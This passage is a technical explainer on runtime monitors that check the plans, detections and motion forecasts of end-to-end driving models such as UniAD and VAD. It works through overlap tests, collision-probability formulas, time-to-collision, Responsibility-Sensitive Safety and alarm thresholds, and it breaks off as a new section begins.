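# Using the detections and motion forecasts of end-to-end driving models for runtime safety monitoring

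## What does an end-to-end driving model output besides its planned path?

An end-to-end driving model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path for a vehicle. Many of these models also output the road users they detect and a forecast of where each one will go. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the driving model while the vehicle drives, can compare these outputs with the planned path. For example, if the plan takes the car through a spot where the model forecasts a cyclist will be in two seconds, the monitor can raise an alarm and trigger a fallback, such as braking or switching to a simpler controller.

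Conventional driving software is a chain of separate programs that detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, each passing finished results such as boxes and paths to the next. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 250 papers, defines an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the plan back through every stage and adjust all the stages together. The idea dates from 1988, when a small neural network called ALVINN produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder data. Some end-to-end models, including UniAD and VAD (both 2023), keep the stages of the conventional design but train them jointly.

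### One frame through UniAD

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a model that uses six cameras covering every direction around the car. At each time step, an image network extracts features from the six images, and an encoder projects them onto a single bird's-eye-view grid (a grid seen from above). The grid has 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, so it extends about 51 metres in every direction from the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the model drives). Each cell holds 256 numbers, and what they represent was learned in training rather than specified by the designers.

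UniAD next detects objects, starting with 900 queries, each a vector of 256 numbers that gathers information from the grid about one possible object. A decoder turns each query into a box with a position, length, width, height and heading, plus a class such as car or pedestrian and a confidence score between 0 and 1. While driving, UniAD keeps a new object if its score reaches 0.4 and one it is already tracking if its score reaches 0.35, according to Hu and colleagues' supplement. A pedestrian who scores 0.39 on first sight is therefore missing from the output. UniAD carries an accepted object's query into the next frame, so the same car keeps the same identity number, and deletes the query only after two seconds of low scores. This lets it keep track of an object that is briefly hidden, for example behind a van.

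A second set of queries produces a map of lanes, dividers, pedestrian crossings and drivable area. The forecasting stage combines this map with the tracked road users and outputs six alternative paths for each of them. Each path has a score for how likely it is and consists of twelve positions half a second apart. A car nearing a junction might get one path straight on with a high score and a left turn with a lower one. Internally, UniAD describes each forecast position with the five parameters of a bell-shaped distribution, but the final output keeps only the two coordinates. A monitor's designer who wants the information about spread has to retrieve it from inside the model.

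UniAD also predicts occupancy, the probability that a road user covers each cell of the grid, now and at four later moments up to two seconds ahead. Occupancy describes the ground a road user covers, whereas a forecast path represents the road user as a moving point with an identity.

The planner runs last. UniAD also has a query for the ego vehicle, which passes through tracking and forecasting with the other queries. The planner combines this query with a navigation command (left, right or straight on), updates it again with information from the grid, and decodes it into a planned trajectory of six waypoints over three seconds. Before outputting the trajectory, UniAD shifts the waypoints away from cells it predicts will be occupied.

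UniAD's outputs cover different time spans. The motion forecasts run for six seconds, the plan for three and the occupancy map for two, so a monitor that relies on occupancy alone cannot check the last second of the plan. UniAD is also slow. It processes 1.8 frames per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, so it produces new boxes and a new plan about every 0.56 seconds.

### How VAD differs

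*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the occupancy map and the tracking stage to run faster, and describes the scene with points and lines. Its map has up to 100 lines of 20 points each for lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. For each road user, VAD outputs a location, size, orientation and class score, plus several future paths with a probability for each. The plan again covers three seconds. On a consumer graphics card, the standard version runs at 4.5 frames per second and a reduced version at 16.8.

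VAD does not track objects, so its boxes in one frame are not linked to those in the next. A monitor that should react only when the same cyclist has been on a collision course for three consecutive frames has to match the boxes itself. VAD also has a shorter range, covering an area of 60 by 30 metres compared with UniAD's 102 by 102.

### Decoded outputs and the features behind them

Boxes, forecasts, maps and occupancy are intermediate outputs. They have a physical meaning, so an engineer can draw them on a screen and compare them with the street. The grid cells and queries are hidden features, the internal vectors that the network decodes into its outputs. Many papers call them tokens or latents.

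UniAD's planner takes in the ego query and the grid, both of which are hidden features. VAD's planner takes in the queries for road users and map elements, along with their decoded positions but no other decoded values. Neither planner therefore receives the complete boxes. Some later designs run the planner in parallel with the other decoders, so it receives none of their results. The boxes and the plan are decoded separately from largely the same features, and they can be inconsistent with each other.

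In one scene shown by Hu and colleagues, a car approaches a junction at speed, and UniAD's tracker misses it in one frame but detects it in the next. A stationary car nearby goes undetected in both frames. Yet the planner's attention weights, which show where on the grid it draws information from, are high at both cars. Hu and colleagues count this as robustness, and for the planner it may be. But a monitor that reads the list of detected boxes would have missed the stationary car. This is a single hand-picked scene, and a high attention weight does not prove that the car changed the plan, but it shows that the planner can attend to objects missing from the detections.

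One reason to decode the boxes, even if the planner can do without them, is that they can help train the network. A recorded drive supplies only one correct path per moment, which is little training signal for a large network, whereas the labelled boxes and paths of other road users supply hundreds of corrections. Hu and colleagues measured the effect by training UniAD with and without the extra tasks. With planning alone, 0.773% of plans collided. Adding tracking, mapping and motion forecasting lowered the rate to 0.717%, and adding occupancy prediction as well lowered it to 0.430%, though part of that last drop may come from shifting the waypoints, which needs the occupancy map. The extra tasks do not help automatically. When they ran as separate branches on a shared base, the collision rate was 0.941%, higher than with planning alone.

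The other reason for these extra outputs is inspection. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auxiliary supervision, which is used in training and can then be removed, from auxiliary interfaces, which remain visible while the vehicle drives. The interfaces help with debugging and safety monitoring, but they take extra computing time and need calibration, which means making sure that about eight in ten objects scored at 0.8 are real. If a manufacturer removes the extra decoders from the deployed model to save time, this kind of monitor loses the outputs it depends on.

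### The collision loss

Both models learn to plan mainly by imitating the paths that human drivers took. Imitation alone penalises a 30-centimetre error equally whether it leads into an empty lane or into a parked car. Training for both models therefore also includes a collision loss, which penalises plans that come too close to other road users.

UniAD computes it from overlap. For each time step $t$ and road user $i$ it places a box of the ego vehicle's size at the planned waypoint, enlarges its width and length by a margin $\delta$, and measures the overlap with the road user's box $b_{i,t}$:

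$$L_{\text{col}}(\delta)=\sum_{i,t}\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}(\hat\tau_t,\,w+\delta,\,l+\delta),\;b_{i,t}\big)$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 square metres each that share 2 square metres have an IoU of 2/18, or 0.11. UniAD computes this loss with margins of 0, 0.5 and 1 metre and sums the results with weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, so a real overlap increases the loss far more than a near miss.

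VAD bases its loss on distances. At each time step it finds the closest road user and penalises any shortfall below 1.5 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthways. If the closest car is 1 metre to the side and 2 metres ahead, the penalty for that step is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. The loss is the average over all time steps, so if there are six steps and the other five have no penalty, the loss is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

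A model trained with a collision penalty still plans some collisions because the penalty is only one term in a weighted sum, and training can trade a slightly higher penalty for a closer match to the human path. In UniAD, adding the collision loss modestly cut the collision rate at three seconds, from 1.58% to 1.39%. Increasing the weight of this loss can make the model over-cautious. Hu and colleagues describe UniAD being too cautious about an oncoming vehicle on a dark, narrow street, and suggest a smaller weight as a possible remedy. Jiang and colleagues compute VAD's collision loss against the model's own predictions, counting only road users with a confidence of at least 0.5 and only the most likely path of each, so a cyclist whom VAD fails to detect adds nothing to the loss.

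The loss is computed only during training, not while the vehicle is driving. The trained network tends to avoid collisions in situations like those it trained on, but recorded driving contains few dangerous ones. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the remaining collisions to that scarcity. Their figures for UniAD also show that its collision rate depends heavily on the test. Hu and colleagues had reported an average of 0.31% on ordinary recorded traffic. Xiong and colleagues marked about 8% of plans on the same dataset as collisions, but they counted any approach within 1 metre and left out the final shifting of waypoints. In simulated emergencies, UniAD crashed in 88.6% of runs.

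### One part drives, another checks

If training cannot guarantee a safe plan, another component has to catch unsafe ones. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposes dividing the vehicle's software into an actuator and a monitor. "Actuator" here means the part that does the driving, rather than a motor or brake cylinder. Koopman and Wagner's slides describe it as machine-learning software that "usually works" but might sometimes be unsafe. The monitor runs an acceptance test on each plan the actuator proposes, and a rejected plan triggers the fallback.

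A monitor is attractive because engineers can focus their safety proof on it instead of on the learned part, which Koopman and Wagner saw significant obstacles to certifying. The monitor can be much simpler, and simple enough to verify with established software safety methods. If it catches every dangerous plan, bad plans from the learned part make the car stop too often but don't make it crash.

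UniAD and VAD fit the role of the actuator. A monitor that reads their boxes and forecasts fits the monitor role less well, because it relies on the component it is meant to check. If the network fails to detect a bus, the planner may drive into it while the monitor reports a clear road. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault disables both the planner and the monitor. The alternative is a second perception system, which needs additional computing power and makes its own mistakes.

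### Tests and scores

An open-loop test scores the model's plan against recorded driving without carrying it out. Suppose the human driver covered 18 metres in the next two seconds and the model plans to cover 20. The test records an error of 2 metres and moves on to the next recorded picture, taken from where the human was. A closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, carries the plan out. The simulated car moves 20 metres, so a stopped van that was 26 metres away is now 6 metres away, instead of the 8 metres the human driver would have left, and the model has to plan again from there.

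Open-loop tests are easy to run and use real images, but Chen and colleagues list several faults. The tests cannot show whether a model recovers from its own drift, and they count any reasonable choice the human driver did not make, such as merging a little later, as an error. They also let a model score well by using shortcuts. When Jiang and colleagues added the car's own motion status to VAD's inputs, its average error fell from 0.72 to 0.37 metres, though its perception of other traffic had not improved. They left that input out of their main results for this reason.

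A monitor needs its own metrics, such as precision and recall. Suppose 80 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, and a monitor raises 100 alarms, 40 of them correct. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 40%. Its recall, the share of unsafe plans it catches, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The other 60 alarms are false alarms, and the 40 unsafe plans without an alarm are missed hazards. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision, so Xiong and colleagues report precision at fixed levels of recall.

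AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unsafe case scores higher in five of the six unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

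A monitor with a good AUROC can still be useless, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare danger is. If only 8 of the 1,000 plans were unsafe, which is closer to real traffic, the monitor with 100 alarms would catch 4 of them and raise about 65 false alarms at the same recall and false-alarm rate. Its precision would drop from 40% to about 6%.

Four benchmarks supply most of the test cases:

- nuScenes is a dataset of 1,000 recorded street scenes of about 20 seconds each, with labelled boxes twice a second; as Li (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, notes, it is the usual open-loop test for end-to-end planners.
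- CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with computer-graphics streets, for closed-loop tests.
- Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA.
- NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop simulator that uses a neural network to render realistic camera images of three kinds of imminent collision: with a stationary object, from the side and head-on.

Monitors are still usually tested on UniAD and VAD, although neither model is recent. Their code and trained weights are public, they output both boxes and forecasts, and they run in NeuroNCAP, which was one reason Xiong and colleagues chose them. Results from them may not carry over to every newer planner. Jiang's *VADv2*, the successor to VAD, replaces the single planned path with a probability distribution over a fixed set of possible actions, and the survey by Guan and colleagues covers planners that simulate the consequences of a manoeuvre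 or reason in language. World4Drive, also in the survey, learns to plan without any human-labelled boxes or maps, so a monitor built to read such outputs would probably get little usable input from it.

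## How are detections and forecasts turned into a collision alarm?

A monitor compares the planned trajectory with the model's forecasts. It selects the detections to check, draws a box for each vehicle at each time step, looks for overlapping boxes, and computes a risk from the overlaps. If the risk stays above a threshold for long enough, the monitor raises an alarm.

In this example, an ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a crossing point 20 m ahead of its front bumper. Another car is approaching the same point from the side at 4 m/s, with its centre 8 m away. The model forecasts two paths for this car: it yields and stops 6 m short of the point (probability 0.7), or it drives on and occupies the point at both 2.0 and 2.5 seconds from now (probability 0.3). Both cars are 4.084 m long and 1.85 m wide, the size that UniAD's collision loss uses for the ego vehicle.

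### Selecting detections and placing boxes

Xiong and colleagues specify a complete rule of this type as a baseline for their learned monitor, RiskMonitor. For VAD and two similar planners, GenAD and SparseDrive, the rule keeps detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. For UniAD, it keeps every road user that the tracker passes to the forecasting stage. A higher confidence cut-off removes more phantom objects, but also more real ones.

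When the ego vehicle stands still, UniAD's tracker sometimes detects it as another car, and the rule then finds an overlap between the vehicle and itself. This gave 22 harmless samples a non-zero score. Xiong and colleagues kept these detections because a learned monitor would receive them too, but a deployed monitor could discard any box that coincides with its own vehicle.

The rule places a road user's future boxes by adding the forecast displacements to the centre of the detected box. Planners differ in whether they give each position relative to the starting point or to the previous position, in the axes they use, and in the timing of the first waypoint. Misreading these conventions can shift every forecast by half a second or point it in the wrong direction. To rule this out, Xiong and colleagues ran the rule on the true future boxes and the true heading of the ego vehicle, and confirmed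 that it reproduced the known collision label for every validation sample.

The planned trajectory consists of points without headings, so the rule turns the ego box to face along the line from one waypoint to the next. When the car is barely moving, noise dominates this direction and would make the box spin, so the rule keeps the previous heading for steps shorter than 10 cm.

### Testing for overlap

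Two rectangles are apart if a straight line fits between them. The separating axis test checks this by projecting both rectangles onto the directions of their sides, four in all. If the projections leave a gap in any direction, the rectangles do not overlap. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) presents a planner for ordinary processors that saves time by running a faster check first. The planner encloses every vehicle in a rectangle aligned with the map's axes and drops all pairs whose enclosing rectangles do not touch. It runs the full test only on the remaining pairs, several at a time.

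In the crossing example, the ego vehicle's front is 5 m short of the crossing point at 1.5 seconds. At 2.0 seconds it reaches the point, where the other car would be, and the boxes overlap. At 2.5 seconds the front is 5 m past the point, but the rear is only 0.92 m past it. The other car extends 0.925 m to each side of its path, so the boxes still overlap, but by less than a centimetre. By 3.0 seconds the ego vehicle is clear. Such a small overlap is one reason to add a safety margin, which Xiong and colleagues set at 1 m.

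Checking for overlap only at the waypoints leaves gaps. At 10 m/s the ego vehicle moves 5 m between half-second steps but is only about 4.1 m long, so successive boxes leave 0.9 m of road uncovered. At 20 m/s the gap is almost 6 m, enough for a pedestrian to cross the path without overlapping a box. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the smallest distance between each road user and the whole area that the ego box sweeps. A distance above 1 m counts as safe and one below 0.1 m as a collision, with a linear scale in between, so 0.55 m scores 0.5. The paper uses this calculation on recorded traffic to produce training labels, but a monitor could use it on forecasts. A graded score also separates a near miss from an empty road, which both score zero in a plain overlap test.

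A collision check that uses crude geometry can report collisions that never happened. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues examined the check that researchers had been using to score planners on nuScenes. The check draws the other road users on a grid and tests whether the ego box covers an occupied cell. When they ran it on the trajectories that the human drivers had driven, it reported a collision rate of 0.38%.

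One cause was that the ego box kept its original orientation while the car turned. Rotating the box to follow the path lowered the rate to 0.32%. The rest came from the grid's half-metre cells, which could make a car waiting close to another at a red light appear to touch it. Refining the grid from 200 by 200 to 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each about 10 cm wide, lowered the rate to 0.00%.

The same two corrections cut UniAD's measured collision rate from 0.20% to 0.08%, so more than half of the collisions originally counted were measurement errors. Including pedestrians, whom the old check had ignored, then raised the rate to 0.40%. For a monitor, which object classes are checked can matter more than how precise the boxes are.

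Xiong and colleagues' rule still simplifies the shapes, because it copies UniAD's collision loss and replaces each rotated box with an axis-aligned rectangle around it. A car at 45 degrees to the axes covers 7.6 square metres, but its rectangle covers 17.6. Since the rectangle contains the whole car, it causes false alarms but no missed contacts. An ego box that doesn't turn with the ego vehicle can cause both false alarms and missed contacts.

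### Combining overlaps into a risk

The baseline rule checks only the most likely path of each road user and adds up the overlap over all road users and time steps. In the crossing example, the other car yields on its most likely path, so the score is zero and the monitor raises no alarm despite a 30% chance of a collision. A high score does not mean a severe crash, because overlap does not measure speed.

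The alternative is to check every forecast path and add up the probabilities of those that hit the plan. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) does this for every pair of an ego path $i$ and a path $j$ of the other vehicle:

$$P(\text{collision})=\sum_{i,j} I(i,j)\;p_{\text{ego},i}\;p_{\text{other},j}$$

Here $I(i,j)$ is 1 if the two paths collide at any time and 0 otherwise. UniAD and VAD output a single plan, so $p_{\text{ego}}$ is 1 and the example gives 0 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The end-to-end planner in *PPAD* (2023) uses similar weighting in training. Its collision loss, unlike VAD's, weights every forecast path by the model's confidence in it.

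The order of the calculation matters. A monitor has to combine the time steps within each forecast path before it combines the paths. Suppose it instead works out the risk at each time step, finds 0.3 at 2.0 seconds and 0.3 at 2.5 seconds, and multiplies the chances of escaping as if the two were independent. It then reports

$$1-0.7\times0.7=0.51$$

This is too high because both overlaps belong to the same forecast path. The other car is in the way at both moments if it drives on, and at neither if it yields. The error grows as the checks become more frequent. With a check every tenth of a second, the crossing path overlaps the plan at six steps, and the same formula gives 1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88, even though the traffic is the same.

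Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, describe this as a general flaw. If a program treats the steps as independent, the computed risk approaches 1 for any path as the steps get finer. They consider independence a reasonable assumption for hazards that arise anew at each moment, such as falling rocks. For a stationary pillar whose position is uncertain, they merge all the areas the robot will sweep and calculate the probability that the pillar is in the combined area. A car that follows one of several forecast paths is more like the pillar than the rocks, because its choice to yield or drive on determines the outcome at both time steps.

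Some planners add the risks of the time steps, which would give 0.6 here. This sum is an upper bound on the total risk and is often far above it. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) adds the risks of the waypoints and compensates by redistributing the permitted risk among them.

Multiplying the probabilities of no collision is easier to justify across different road users. If the first car has a 0.3 chance of colliding with the planned trajectory and a second car has a 0.2 chance, the combined risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. But this again assumes independence, which is doubtful when both cars are responding to the same traffic light.

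### Allowing for errors around each forecast

The overlap test treats each forecast path as exact. Xiong and colleagues also tested a baseline that surrounds every forecast position with a bell-shaped distribution. For road user $a$ at time step $k$, the probability density of being at point $x$ is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of one bell curve per forecast path $m$:

$$p_{a,k}(x)=\sum_{m}\pi_{m}\,\mathcal N\big(x;\,\hat\tau_{a,k,m},\,\Sigma_k\big),\qquad \Sigma_k=k\,\sigma_0\,\mathbf I,\quad \sigma_0=0.856\ \text{m}^2$$

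The weight $\pi_m$ is the probability of the path, $\hat\tau_{a,k,m}$ is the forecast position on that path, and $\Sigma_k$ sets the spread, which is equal in all directions. The standard deviation grows from 0.93 m at half a second to 2.3 m at three seconds. Xiong and colleagues derived these values from the ego vehicle's width, so the spread is the same for a parked lorry and a swerving cyclist.

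The probability of hitting one road user at one time step is the share of this density that falls inside the ego vehicle's footprint $D_k$. The formula then combines road users, and after them time steps:

$$P_{a,k}=\iint_{D_k}p_{a,k}(x)\,dx$$

$$P_k=1-\prod_a\big(1-P_{a,k}\big),\qquad P(\text{collision})=1-\prod_k\big(1-P_k\big)$$

In the crossing example, the standard deviation at 2.0 seconds is 1.85 m. If the other car drives on, its centre has a 0.19 chance of lying inside the ego footprint. Multiplying by the path's probability of 0.3 gives about 0.06. The step at 2.5 seconds adds about 0.02, bringing the total to roughly 0.08. The weighted overlap test gives 0.3.

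Most of the shortfall arises because the formula treats the other car as a point, although two cars collide well before the centre of one is inside the other. Paiola and colleagues handle this by enlarging the region of integration by the shape of the second object. Doing the same here raises the figure for 2.0 seconds from 0.06 to 0.18. The last product in the formula pushes the estimate up, because it treats time steps as independent. The result can still rank plans from safer to riskier, but a value of 0.08 does not mean that 8 in 100 such plans end in a crash.

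### Time-to-collision

Several older rules need only the current positions and speeds. Time-to-collision, as *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines it, is the time until two vehicles meet if both keep their present heading and speed. *Addressing crash-imminent situations caused by human driven vehicle errors* (2021) calculates it in two dimensions as

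$$\text{TTC}=-\frac{\lVert\Delta x\rVert-d_s}{\Delta v\cdot\Delta x\,/\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the position of one vehicle relative to the other, $\Delta v$ is the relative velocity, and $d_s$ is a safety gap. The numerator is the distance left to close. The denominator is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the vehicles approach each other. If the distance is not shrinking, the rule predicts no collision.

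In the crossing example, the distance from the ego vehicle's front to the other car's centre is 21.5 m. It is shrinking at 10.8 m/s, so with no safety gap the time-to-collision is 2.0 seconds. The result would be the same if the model gave a 100% probability that the other car will yield, or if the ego vehicle already planned to brake, because the formula uses neither the forecasts nor the plan.

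The formula can also predict collisions between vehicles that will miss each other. If the other car starts 16 m from the crossing point instead of 8 m, the formula gives about 2.5 seconds. By then the ego vehicle is leaving the crossing point and the other car is still 6 m short of it. *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017) found related errors in simulated encounters. Time-to-collision calculated separately along each axis differed considerably from the moment when a collision was most likely. Accurate results required modeling the vehicle's full shape and random variation in its motion.

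Benchmarks deal with this by narrowing the rule. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated traffic, a vehicle's time-to-collision with the self-driving car counts only if that car is ahead, overlaps it enough sideways and has a similar heading. These filters remove many false alarms, but they would probably also remove the crossing car, whose heading differs by 90 degrees. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving, uses the plan and bounding boxes instead. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), it projects the self-driving car's box one second ahead from every time step of the plan, at constant speed and heading, and checks for collisions that would be the car's fault.

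### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Time-to-collision has a blind spot when one car follows another closely at the same speed. The gap is not shrinking, so the formula reports no danger, although the follower could not stop if the car in front braked hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, address this case with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For a rear car at speed $v_r$ behind a front car at speed $v_f$, the minimum safe distance is

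$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

The formula describes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at $a_{\text{acc}}$, and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

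Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s, the response time is half a second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 6.25, or about 14.1 m. If the front car is stopped, the last term is zero and the safe distance rises to 20.4 m. A plan to continue at 10 m/s towards a stopped car 20 m ahead therefore breaks the rule.

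These parameters determine how often a monitor raises an alarm. If they allow for infinitely hard braking by the front car, the monitor must treat every moving car as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic. If they allow only for gentle braking, the guarantee fails whenever someone brakes harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the choice determines what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

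Under RSS, the rear car provably never hits the front car if the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed, and the rear car responds as required when the distance becomes unsafe. The rear car must keep within the acceleration limit during the response time, then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the longitudinal rules, both for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

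The proof assumes that the positions and speeds are correct, but a monitor that takes them from the driving model will also have the model's perception errors. RSS also needs to know where the lanes are, because it measures distances along and across them. The safe-distance formula does not apply to the crossing example because the two cars do not share a lane. RSS handles such cases with separate right-of-way rules.

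### Thresholds and repeated warnings

The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In the crossing example, the risk would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. The mistaken calculation that treats time steps as independent gives a risk of 0.51, which would trigger an alarm at either threshold, so a threshold makes sense only with the formula it was tuned for.

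Cheng, Briand and Xie (*EvoEye*, 2026) set thresholds by running each monitor on safe driving and choosing the value at which 1% or 5% of frames cause an alarm. They tested the monitors on Baidu's Apollo, a driving system with separate modules, in the CARLA simulator. They also treated the time-to-collision cut-off and RSS safety margins as thresholds, and calculated both rules from Apollo's own detections. Even 1% is a lot for a car in daily use, because at UniAD's 1.8 frames per second it means about one frame with a false alarm every minute.

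Requiring several warnings in a row filters out brief errors, such as a phantom car that appears in a single frame. If 5% of frames caused false alarms independently, three in a row would occur at only about one frame in 8,000, but successive frames are not independent. As Xiong and colleagues point out, their three-second prediction windows overlap, so one harmless situation can cause a run of false alarms. They therefore count an unbroken run as a single alarm event.

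Requiring consecutive warnings also reduces the share of collisions detected. In a highway scenario where other cars cut in, Cheng and colleagues' learned monitor detected 81.3% of collisions when one warning was enough and 34.7% when ten in a row were required. SelfOracle, an older monitor that flags unusual camera images, fell from 97.3% to 12.0%. Both results are for the 5% threshold. At an intersection, time-to-collision and RSS detected at most 1.1% of collisions under the ten-warning rule.

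The delay from requiring three consecutive warnings depends on how fast the driving model runs. UniAD produces a plan every 0.56 seconds, so the third warning comes 1.1 seconds after the first. At 10 m/s, the car has covered 11 of the 20 metres to the crossing point by then. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 8.3 m, so the car stops about half a metre short of the crossing point, which is too late because the other car extends 0.925 m to each side of its path. The reduced version of VAD runs at 16.8 frames per second and issues its third warning 0.12 seconds after the first, during which the car travels 1.2 m. The same rule may therefore suit one model and be dangerous for another.

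### What the alarm can report

An overlap check tests each road user, forecast path and time step separately, so its alarm can identify all three. In the crossing example, it could report that car 17's second forecast path, which has a probability of 0.3, overlaps the plan between 2.0 and 2.5 seconds from now. An engineer can compare that with the video. To report this, the monitor has to store the separate results before adding them up, because a total of 0.3 could also come from three cars with a risk of about 0.1 each. Time-to-collision can identify a road user and a time, but no forecast path. RSS can identify a road user and how many metres the gap is short of the safe distance.

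*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for Apollo that checks plans against traffic laws, and illustrates the monitor's input with two tables. One lists the ego vehicle's planned position every two seconds, and the other lists the predicted positions of two cars and a pedestrian at the same times. At two seconds, the ego vehicle is passing a stationary car on its left, and their centres are 2.5 m apart laterally. If both are 1.85 m wide, the gap between them is 0.65 m.

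REDriver scores each plan by how close it comes to breaking a rule. For a rule that must hold at all times, the score is the lowest value at any time step, and a negative score means the plan breaks the rule. Under a rule to stay at least 1 m from every road user, passing the stationary car with a gap of 0.65 m would give a score of 0.65 − 1 = −0.35. Because the score comes from a single moment and a single road user, the monitor can identify both. In this example, an engineer could see that a routine pass of a stationary car had triggered the alarm and that the 1 m margin was too wide for that street.

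## How well do these alarms predict collisions, and do hidden features do better?

Fixed overlap rules predict collisions poorly, and trained monitors do much better. It is less clear whether a trained monitor needs hidden features, because the studies that test these features leave out an important comparison.

On nuScenes, Xiong and colleagues compared their overlap rule, which checks the plan against the model's decoded boxes and forecasts, with RiskMonitor, a small trained network that takes hidden features as input. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.54 for UniAD and 0.60 for VAD, while RiskMonitor reached 0.80 and 0.92.

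### Why the rule does so badly

An AUROC of 0.54 is close to guessing. The overlap rule gives most plans a score of exactly zero, so it works almost like a yes-or-no test. For such a test, the AUROC depends only on the share of unsafe plans it flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of safe plans it flags (the false positive rate, FPR):

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

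A rule that flagged 10% of the unsafe plans and 2% of the safe ones would score 0.54. The real rule also ranks the plans it flags, so this calculation is only approximate for it, but it shows how few of the unsafe plans such a rule may be separating from the safe ones.

The planner's training probably explains much of this. VAD's collision loss penalises plans that come close to the road users VAD predicts, so training has already removed most of the conflicts between plan and forecast that the rule checks for. Many of the remaining collisions involve a road user that the model missed or whose movement it forecast wrongly.

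### How RiskMonitor works

RiskMonitor is trained to predict the collision loss, which measures how far a plan would have overlapped with the true positions of other road users. Xiong and colleagues can compute this loss for recorded drives because later frames show where every labelled road user went. The network's inputs are the hidden features that UniAD or VAD uses for its plan and for the motion of other road users. On the road, where the true future positions are unknown, the network's estimate of the loss serves as the risk score.

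A trained monitor can learn from the driving model's mistakes. Suppose VAD tends to forecast that cars at the kerb will stay parked, but some pull out. The overlap rule relies on the forecast, so it reports no risk. A trained monitor can learn that plans passing close to such cars lead to a high loss more often than the forecasts imply.

However, RiskMonitor differs from the rule in two ways. It reads hidden features instead of decoded outputs, and it was trained on examples of the outcome it is scored on. A network trained on the decoded boxes and forecasts could also learn about the parked cars. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase from 0.60 to 0.92 on VAD comes from the hidden features and how much from training.

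### From precision to alarms

About 8% of UniAD's plans count as unsafe in this test. When RiskMonitor's threshold is low enough to catch half of them, its precision is 31%, almost four times the 8% that random alarms would achieve. In 1,000 frames, it would raise nearly 130 alarms, catching 40 of the 80 unsafe plans, and nearly 90 of the alarms would be false.

At two labelled frames a second, 1,000 frames cover a little over eight minutes of driving, so 90 false alarms in that time is about 640 an hour. Many of them belong to the same alarm event, but if a typical event lasted six frames, the driver would still get more than 100 separate alarms an hour.

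An alarm that frequent could not be used to trigger hard braking. It might still have lower-stakes uses, such as choosing recordings for an engineer to review or slightly increasing the following distance.

RiskMonitor also detected collisions in NeuroNCAP, which simulates imminent crashes. Precision means little there, because UniAD crashes so often that raising an alarm in every run would be correct 88.6% of the time. NeuroNCAP is better suited to testing whether an alarm comes early enough than to estimating how often it would disturb ordinary driving.

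### A trained monitor without hidden features

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether hidden features are necessary by training small networks of the same type on different inputs and comparing how well each predicted VAD's failures on nuScenes.

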